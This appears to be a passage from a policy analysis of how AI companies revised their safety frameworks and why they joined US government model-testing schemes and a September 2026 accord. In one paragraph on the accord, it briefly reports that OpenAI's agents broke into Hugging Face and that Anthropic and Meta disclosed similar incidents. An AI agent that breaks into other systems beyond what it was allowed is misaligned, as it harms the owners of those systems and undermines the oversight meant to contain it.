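Zhu examined eight revisions for which the company had published an account of the changes. These accounts omitted 30 per cent of the material changes and described another 34 per cent so vaguely that a reader could not tell what had changed or in which direction. Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one.

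| Framework | Old version | New version | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Promised to pause on its own | No such promise | Explained at length |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Promised to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | No such promise | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold for AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Described as "sharpened" |
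| OpenAI, first to second | Promised to keep enabling outside research and government access | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Not mentioned |

The radio programme's word "quietly" fits some of the changes but not the best-known one, because Anthropic openly explained why it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI also announced that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar protections.

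xAI was the least open. It revised its framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026, counting a small change to the draft, and published no account of any revision. Zhu found 88 material changes, of which 43 weakened or removed a commitment. One of them replaced a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. At Seoul, xAI had agreed to explain changes in its approach publicly, so its silence is a clearer breach than most of the weakening itself.

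### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required safeguards for each capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make biological or chemical weapons. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to restrict the model, and in some cases pause training. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones.

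Version 3.0, published in early 2026, separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It no longer contains the promise to pause even if others do not. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described what remains as "consideration" of a pause, depending on competitors. Of the 86 material changes that Zhu identified, 56 weakened or removed a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added something new. Version 3.0 also provides for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which the institute's reviewers counted in its favour.

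Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quoted this alongside a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors who pay for expensive training runs will not accept commitments that reduce their returns.

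Anthropic still showed restraint in the months after it weakened its written promises. It held back Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and in June it publicly released a successor with more safeguards. But the public could no longer point to a rule that required this restraint.

### Learning or defection

Companies have a good argument for revising their frameworks. They wrote the first ones before anyone knew which tests would work, and a promise based on a bad test may waste effort without making anyone safer. At the Seoul summit, Anna Makanju of OpenAI particularly praised the commitments' emphasis on refining approaches as the science developed. Some revisions fit this description, such as Google DeepMind's change from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its framework, which strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven.

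Suppose a framework requires expensive security for any model that scores above 50 per cent on a biology test, and later trials show that people using such a model do no better in a laboratory than people without it. If the company raised the threshold in response, it would be learning from evidence. The written rule would be weaker, but protection would not fall, because the danger it was meant to address did not exist. If the company instead raised the threshold because a rival was about to release a similar model, it would be defecting from its commitment, since the danger would be the same as before and the protection would be weaker.

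The most useful test is therefore whether the company changed its mind about the risk or about the burden of keeping its promise. If it learned something new about the risk, it should be able to publish the evidence. The change is also more credible if the company made it well before any of its models approached the threshold, and if the new rule does the same job as the old one. A full list of changes is another good sign, though a company can be open about breaking its promise.

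By this test, Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause was an openly declared defection. The main reason it gave was competition, not evidence that its models were less dangerous than it had thought. Anthropic's defenders can argue, perhaps rightly, that pausing alone might increase the overall risk if less careful developers then took the lead, but version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in such a case, and version 3.0 dropped the promise altogether. Anthropic also had competitors when it first made the promise in 2023, so their existence was not new information. Model Republic reported that Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, acknowledged that the pressure was real but did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions under it.

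Google DeepMind's change to its threshold for AI research is harder to judge. If the company had learned that a doubling of speed was the wrong level, it could have chosen a better number. Instead it removed the number, so outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. That makes the change look more like defection than learning, although Google may have had unpublished technical reasons.

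Anthropic probably complied with the Seoul commitments on a literal reading, because it gave its reasons publicly, as the text requires. On the more natural reading, a company that has promised not to develop a model whose risks it cannot control should not make an exception because others are developing one. The institute found a similar condition in newer statements from Anthropic and OpenAI. In 2026, both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if other developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

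### What would settle whether promises last

Better records would help show whether companies kept their promises. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment and whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions for most of its revisions, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. Companies should also keep old versions online. Zhu found nine cases in which a company replaced a file with a changed version under the same label or address, and two of those changes were material.

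The law has not yet stopped companies from changing their safety frameworks without clearly saying what changed. California's SB 53 requires companies to give reasons for material changes, but not to list the changes. In three revisions made before the law took effect, 60 per cent of changes were unannounced or vaguely announced, compared with 67 per cent in five revisions made afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference. The EU's AI Office is better placed to track changes, because companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU code must send it each updated framework within five business days. It could compare the versions and publish the results.

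Records of revisions would still not show whether a company follows its current framework. To check that, an outsider would need to know when models reached a threshold, which safeguards were ready each time, and whether the company delayed the release. The most informative cases would be those where a competitor was ahead, because the company would then have the most to lose by stopping. If companies reported such cases to an auditor, even confidentially, the auditor could publish how often they stopped and how often they changed the rule instead.

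## Why companies joined or declined United States testing schemes, 2024 to 2026

Microsoft has agreed to let the US government test its models but did not sign the White House accord of September 2026. Meta largely drafted that accord, although it was not among the companies with announced testing agreements in May. Within five months, much the same group of companies had to decide whether to join a testing agreement, a confidential review framework and a public pledge. Their different choices are some of the best evidence about why developers take part.

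| Company | CAISI testing agreement | White House meeting on the framework, August 2026 | Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Attended | Signed |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Attended | Signed |
| Google | May 2026 | Attended | Signed |
| xAI | May 2026 | Not reported | Signed |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Attended | Did not sign |
| Meta | None announced by May 2026 | Attended | Signed |
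| Nvidia | None announced by May 2026 | Attended | Signed |
| Amazon | None announced by May 2026 | Not reported | Did not sign |

Reporters did not name everyone at the August meeting, so xAI and Amazon may have been there too.

### What the testing agreements give the government

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It said it would receive major new models before and after their public release, and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks.

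The institute and its British counterpart later published reports on the two models they had tested together before release, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The reports covered which abilities they tested and how the models performed. Because the agreements themselves stayed private, outsiders don't know whether a company must offer every major model, how long the testers get, or how much notice a company must give before leaving. No statute requires a company to keep such an agreement, so it can presumably withdraw, at the risk of losing officials' goodwill.

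OpenAI and Anthropic signed their 2024 testing agreements in the same week that California's legislature passed SB 1047, a broad safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed. The timing fits more than one explanation. OpenAI opposed the bill, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the agreement partly because he wanted testing to happen at the national level. The company may have hoped that federal testing would make a state law look unnecessary. But Anthropic had just told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, so it had less reason to sign an agreement to prevent the law.

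Government testing can also be useful to the company. In 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI staff had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to want those flaws found.

### Mythos and the agreements of May 2026

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed about 20 months after the first two companies. The government's attitude and the models both changed during that time.

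In spring 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. It had given the model to 50 organisations to find and repair such flaws, and it wanted to add another 70. According to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, the White House opposed the expansion, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both existing users and the government. Anthropic did not say whether it would challenge the administration's authority to limit who got the model.

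On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that officials were discussing a plan to require the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI's three new agreements followed a day later.

The three companies must have been negotiating their agreements for more than a day, so one day's news cannot explain them. But the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had met technology companies and trade groups the week before, and it was also discussing the Pentagon plan. The three companies may well have known that compulsory tests were possible. That would have given a company that sells to government agencies a reason to cooperate, whatever its rivals did.

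However, Mythos also gave developers a reason to want testing for its own sake. Each could expect its next model to have similar abilities, and the US government employs more people who know how foreign hackers work than almost any company does. The timing therefore fits both pressure and shared interest. It fits less well with the explanation that companies joined because it was easy, since handing over an unreleased model was presumably no harder in 2024 than in 2026. That argument would fail if the institute, which was new and small in 2024, had not asked the other three companies then, and no public record shows whether it did.

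### The order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI testing on 21 May, and the White House invited the heads of AI companies to the Oval Office to watch. He cancelled the event after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of America's lead over China.

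He signed a revised version twelve days later. The May draft had provided for government access to a model for up to 90 days, which the signed order cut to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR (2026), a lobbying firm. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter period "a minor win for the tech industry". He thought the rest of the order was largely unchanged, and that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

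Under the text the White House issued, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets a classified threshold for a "covered frontier model" that concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would apparently not be covered.

A company can give the government access, ask whether a model still in development is likely to count as covered, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer a week and still take part.

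The order's bar on compulsory licensing gives companies only limited protection. It stops officials from using the testing provisions to create a licence, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. These include the Commerce Department's control over exports of sensitive technology, which the department used against Anthropic that same month.

### The export-control directive

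The department's Bureau of Industry and Security directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center wrote that the bureau had apparently acted on another company's warning that foreign adversaries could get around the models' limits on finding software flaws. The classified testing process in Trump's order could not have been running yet.

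Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that after Anthropic shut both models down, the government worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they went back on the market.

This very strong pressure fell on a company that was already taking part in a voluntary scheme. Anthropic had had a testing agreement for almost two years and said it had tested these same models with officials, but it was still subject to a compulsory order. Another developer could have concluded that joining was pointless, or that it needed to involve officials much more closely before its next release.

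Forlini reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had also given the government access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release. Both companies may have been trying to avoid Anthropic's experience, but both already had testing agreements and might have done the same under them anyway. It is also unclear whether officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 or only tested it, so their work with OpenAI is much weaker evidence of pressure than the directive to Anthropic.

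### The framework of August 2026

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies, and staff from several of them went to the White House the next day to review the framework.

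Reporters learned some of the framework's contents from people at the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define what counts as state of the art or as a national security risk. It excludes open models, and seemed likely to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible.

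During the 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) took this to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government examined it. If so, the framework would do more than delay a product launch by 30 days. Developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments, so a month without the best one would slow work on its successor. The framework would also restrict internal use to some extent, which earlier schemes had mostly ignored.

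The exclusion of open models has a practical explanation. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Their developers have no reason to submit them to Washington. But the exclusion also covers any American company that publishes its weights. Some observers thought it would help companies trying to catch up by giving them fewer obstacles. Others told Nolan that it could hurt them, because customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". If customers do, a company might want to join for the approval even if it doubted that the tests were useful.

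### Who takes part

The White House has not published a list of participants. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* named Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies in the process. Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting had agreed to the proposed arrangement, but her source said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Forlini's sources also mentioned "a variety of smaller companies". Even a complete list of attendees would not show which companies take part, because a company can agree to an arrangement without submitting a model.

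Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the framework's details. The classified threshold is one reason for secrecy, but the order did not classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished as of 10 September. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

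At the start of September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the legal authority for it and the names of the participating companies, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). In a court motion, the group argued that the executive branch had asserted a new and undisclosed authority over frontier models (Protect Democracy, 2026).

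The government handed over 132 pages within two weeks. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic who saw them, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

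### How voluntary the testing is

Lawyers and campaigners disagreed about whether the order was really voluntary from the day Trump signed it. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that it was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'", and in August called the framework a "de facto licensing regime". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but with mandatory implications.

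Refusing a legally voluntary scheme can still be expensive. Suppose a new model would earn $10 million a day, and an export-control directive would take it off the market for 60 days, costing the company $600 million. If a government review delays the launch by the full 30 days, it costs $300 million, so a company that cares only about this money should join if doing so lowers the chance of a directive by more than 50 percentage points. If the review mostly overlaps with the company's own final tests and adds five days, it costs $50 million, and the threshold falls to about 8 points. A full 90-day delay, which the May draft would have allowed, would cost $900 million, more than the directive itself.

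The figures are invented and count late sales as lost sales, but they illustrate why companies fought over the length of the review and why the request for nearly finished models matters. A company has done most of its own testing by that stage, so more of the government's 30 days delays the release.

Pressure to cooperate can work only if a company thinks cooperating will make a directive less likely, and Anthropic's experience gave it reason to doubt that. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Such goodwill has some value when officials have wide discretion. They have a great deal of it when neither the threshold nor the framework is public, because a company cannot point to a published rule and show that it complied.

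Companies could still refuse, apparently, at least for a while. Officials were still pressing Meta in June to let them review its AI, and no penalty against Meta became public. Amazon had no agreement and is not known to have suffered for it. So the schemes were voluntary in the sense that a large company could refuse and stay in business, but the directive to Anthropic probably made developers more reluctant to do so.

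### How the September accord came about

The idea for the White House Accord on Super Intelligence came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. He sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, and their conversation led to the accord. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before Trump's lunch with AI executives on 29 September. Huang helped win support among the guests. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, took this account from Semafor and Politico, which each had several sources. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

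The accord's four promises cover internal controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight. The controls must monitor a model's abilities and its "alignment", meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. The staff who check the controls must have enough authority to keep models from hacking into other systems.

These promises respond to security incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar incidents. On the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had disregarded staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face hack. Companies shared an interest in reassuring the public, and Huang told reporters that "Safety is how trust is earned". But if OpenAI did disregard the warnings, that interest was not enough to make it act on them earlier in the year.

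Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, stressed that the accord was only "a start", whereas Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership (Basu). Amodei's reasons for signing are unclear. He wanted stronger rules and may have thought that a weak accord was better than none. He may also have wanted to avoid a conspicuous refusal at the president's table, since Trump's supporters already regarded him as an opponent.

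Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with people who misused AI. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act against a company that breaks a public promise.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, so their companies had a chance to sign. Neither company is known to have given a reason for not signing.

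The burden of complying doesn't convincingly explain why Microsoft didn't sign, because it had already accepted government testing, which looks more demanding than a page of principles with no penalties or deadlines. A large listed company might worry that shareholders would sue if it broke a promise about an outside audit or a board committee, but Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are also large listed companies, and all three signed.

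Government pressure does not explain the two absences either. Microsoft and Amazon sell so much cloud computing to federal agencies that they have as much to lose from displeasing the government as almost any signatory, so they would probably have signed if the administration had insisted. It may not have insisted, because six leading companies were enough for an announcement. Microsoft may also have felt that its testing agreement had already earned it enough goodwill.

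Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to other developers' models, so they may have regarded the accord as a matter for those developers. Nvidia signed although it is a chipmaker, perhaps because it depends on the US government for licences to sell its most advanced chips in China and because Huang had helped to organise the accord. Microsoft and Amazon may also have disliked signing a text that a competitor had written. They may have needed more time to decide than they had at the lunch, but this seems less likely because neither had joined by December.

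### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord set no deadlines. In early December, the six signatories met with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House then published the following deadlines, which Stan reported.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, take on an outside auditor, and publish a dated roadmap for technical controls |
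| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and aim to convene independent board members to check compliance |

Outsiders will at least be able to check whether the roadmaps appear on time. Some of the other commitments require little of companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, which have had safety teams for years. The dates are also in an odd order, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. The company writes those standards itself and promises only to "aim" for the board meeting. If the committee meets in January, it will be reviewing compliance with rules that may be a few days old.

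Still, the companies accepted more in December than they had in September, though no new law required them to. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force, and by December members of Congress had drafted bills that would go much further. The bargaining model of voluntary agreements predicts that companies will accept more as the threat of legislation grows. But the companies may equally have been filling in the details of a one-page document that they had described from the start as a beginning.

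### The dispute over CAISI's independence

Companies' reasons for accepting government tests also depend on who runs them. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but in about April 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited the White House's science and technology policy director, Michael Kratsios, and its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed both claims to The Information. A White House official had mentioned coordination problems to The Information.

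The centre's leadership was also unstable. Its director lost the job in April within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. In November, ABC News reported that, according to two former officials, the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

In June, officials also told the centre to pause public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the matter with Cairncross and Kratsios in a letter that month (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Agencies finished the framework, one part of the work under the order, in August, but the centre was still not publishing in November.

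Critics worry that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry, or let politics decide questions about cybersecurity and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, argued that oversight belonged in a civilian agency and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Others argue that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps money if it were closer to the president. The centre's budget is small, and OpenAI had asked policymakers to give it more support.

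Both sides have a point, because a tester needs both resources and independence. But a larger budget would not reassure the public much if nobody outside the government could read the results. There is no evidence so far that officials altered a finding, but the concern is that outsiders could not tell if they did, now that publication has stopped.

Both changes gave companies more reason to take part. A bad result is less embarrassing when the centre doesn't publish it, and refusing access looks more like a snub to the president when the centre's staff answer to the White House. Because both happened in 2026, it is very hard to tell from the dates alone which change led companies to join.

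### Comparing the three explanations

Meta's record best supports the sceptics, who think companies sign commitments that require little of them. Zuckerberg reportedly lobbied against the May draft, which provided for up to 90 days of government access, and in June Meta still had not agreed to federal review. By August, when Meta's staff attended a meeting on the framework, the government's review period was down to 30 days and open models were exempt. In September Zuckerberg wrote a pledge with no penalties and no timeline, and Meta signed it at once.

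xAI does not fit this pattern so neatly. Musk joined the campaign against the order a couple of weeks after his company had agreed to government testing. He may have objected to the 90 days or to the NSA's role, and not to testing as such.

Pressure explains the timing better than the small burden of joining does, particularly in May, when three companies signed during the week in which officials were discussing compulsory tests. It explains the lobbying less well, because Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks could not have stopped a signing ceremony overnight if officials could simply dictate terms. The government and the companies seem to have been bargaining, each with leverage over the other. The administration could take a model off the market, and the companies could tell a president who cared about beating China that his order would slow America down.

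Supporters of voluntary schemes can point to Anthropic and OpenAI, which in 2024 signed an agreement that gave the government real access when no official was threatening to withdraw their models. Both companies kept to it under a president with very different views on AI. OpenAI's request that Congress give CAISI more money also suggests that the company valued the testing, though it may have had another motive, since it wants federal rules to replace state ones.

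The three explanations may each be right about different decisions. But the companies did not all agree on which schemes were more burdensome, since Microsoft accepted testing and not the pledge, while Meta took the pledge first. Pressure alone also does not easily explain why two of the government's largest technology suppliers went to the president's lunch and left without signing.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

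The most useful records would be dated invitations. If CAISI asked Google, Microsoft and xAI for access in 2024 and they refused until May 2026, the most likely reason they changed their minds would be the discussions about compulsory testing. If it first asked them in April 2026 and they agreed within weeks, they were not reluctant and did not need to be pressured. Drafts of the agreements would also help, because they would show whether the terms became easier during the talks.

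Researchers studying the framework would want to know how many covered models each company submitted, and when. A company that takes part mainly out of fear would probably submit fewer models, or submit them later, while officials are paying attention to something else, whereas one that values the tests would probably keep submitting them. The government could publish these figures without revealing anything about a model's weaknesses, and a court may still order it to release some of the documents that Protect Democracy has asked for.

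The January deadlines are an earlier, rougher test. A company that signed for the publicity can hire an auditor, give it a narrow task and do nothing more. If some of the six let their auditors see unreleased models, or publish standards that would have delayed one of their own recent launches, they will have taken on a burden that nobody has yet imposed on them. If Microsoft or Amazon signs in the meantime, the date will matter less than what had just changed, whether that was the text, the government's demands or the company's own models.
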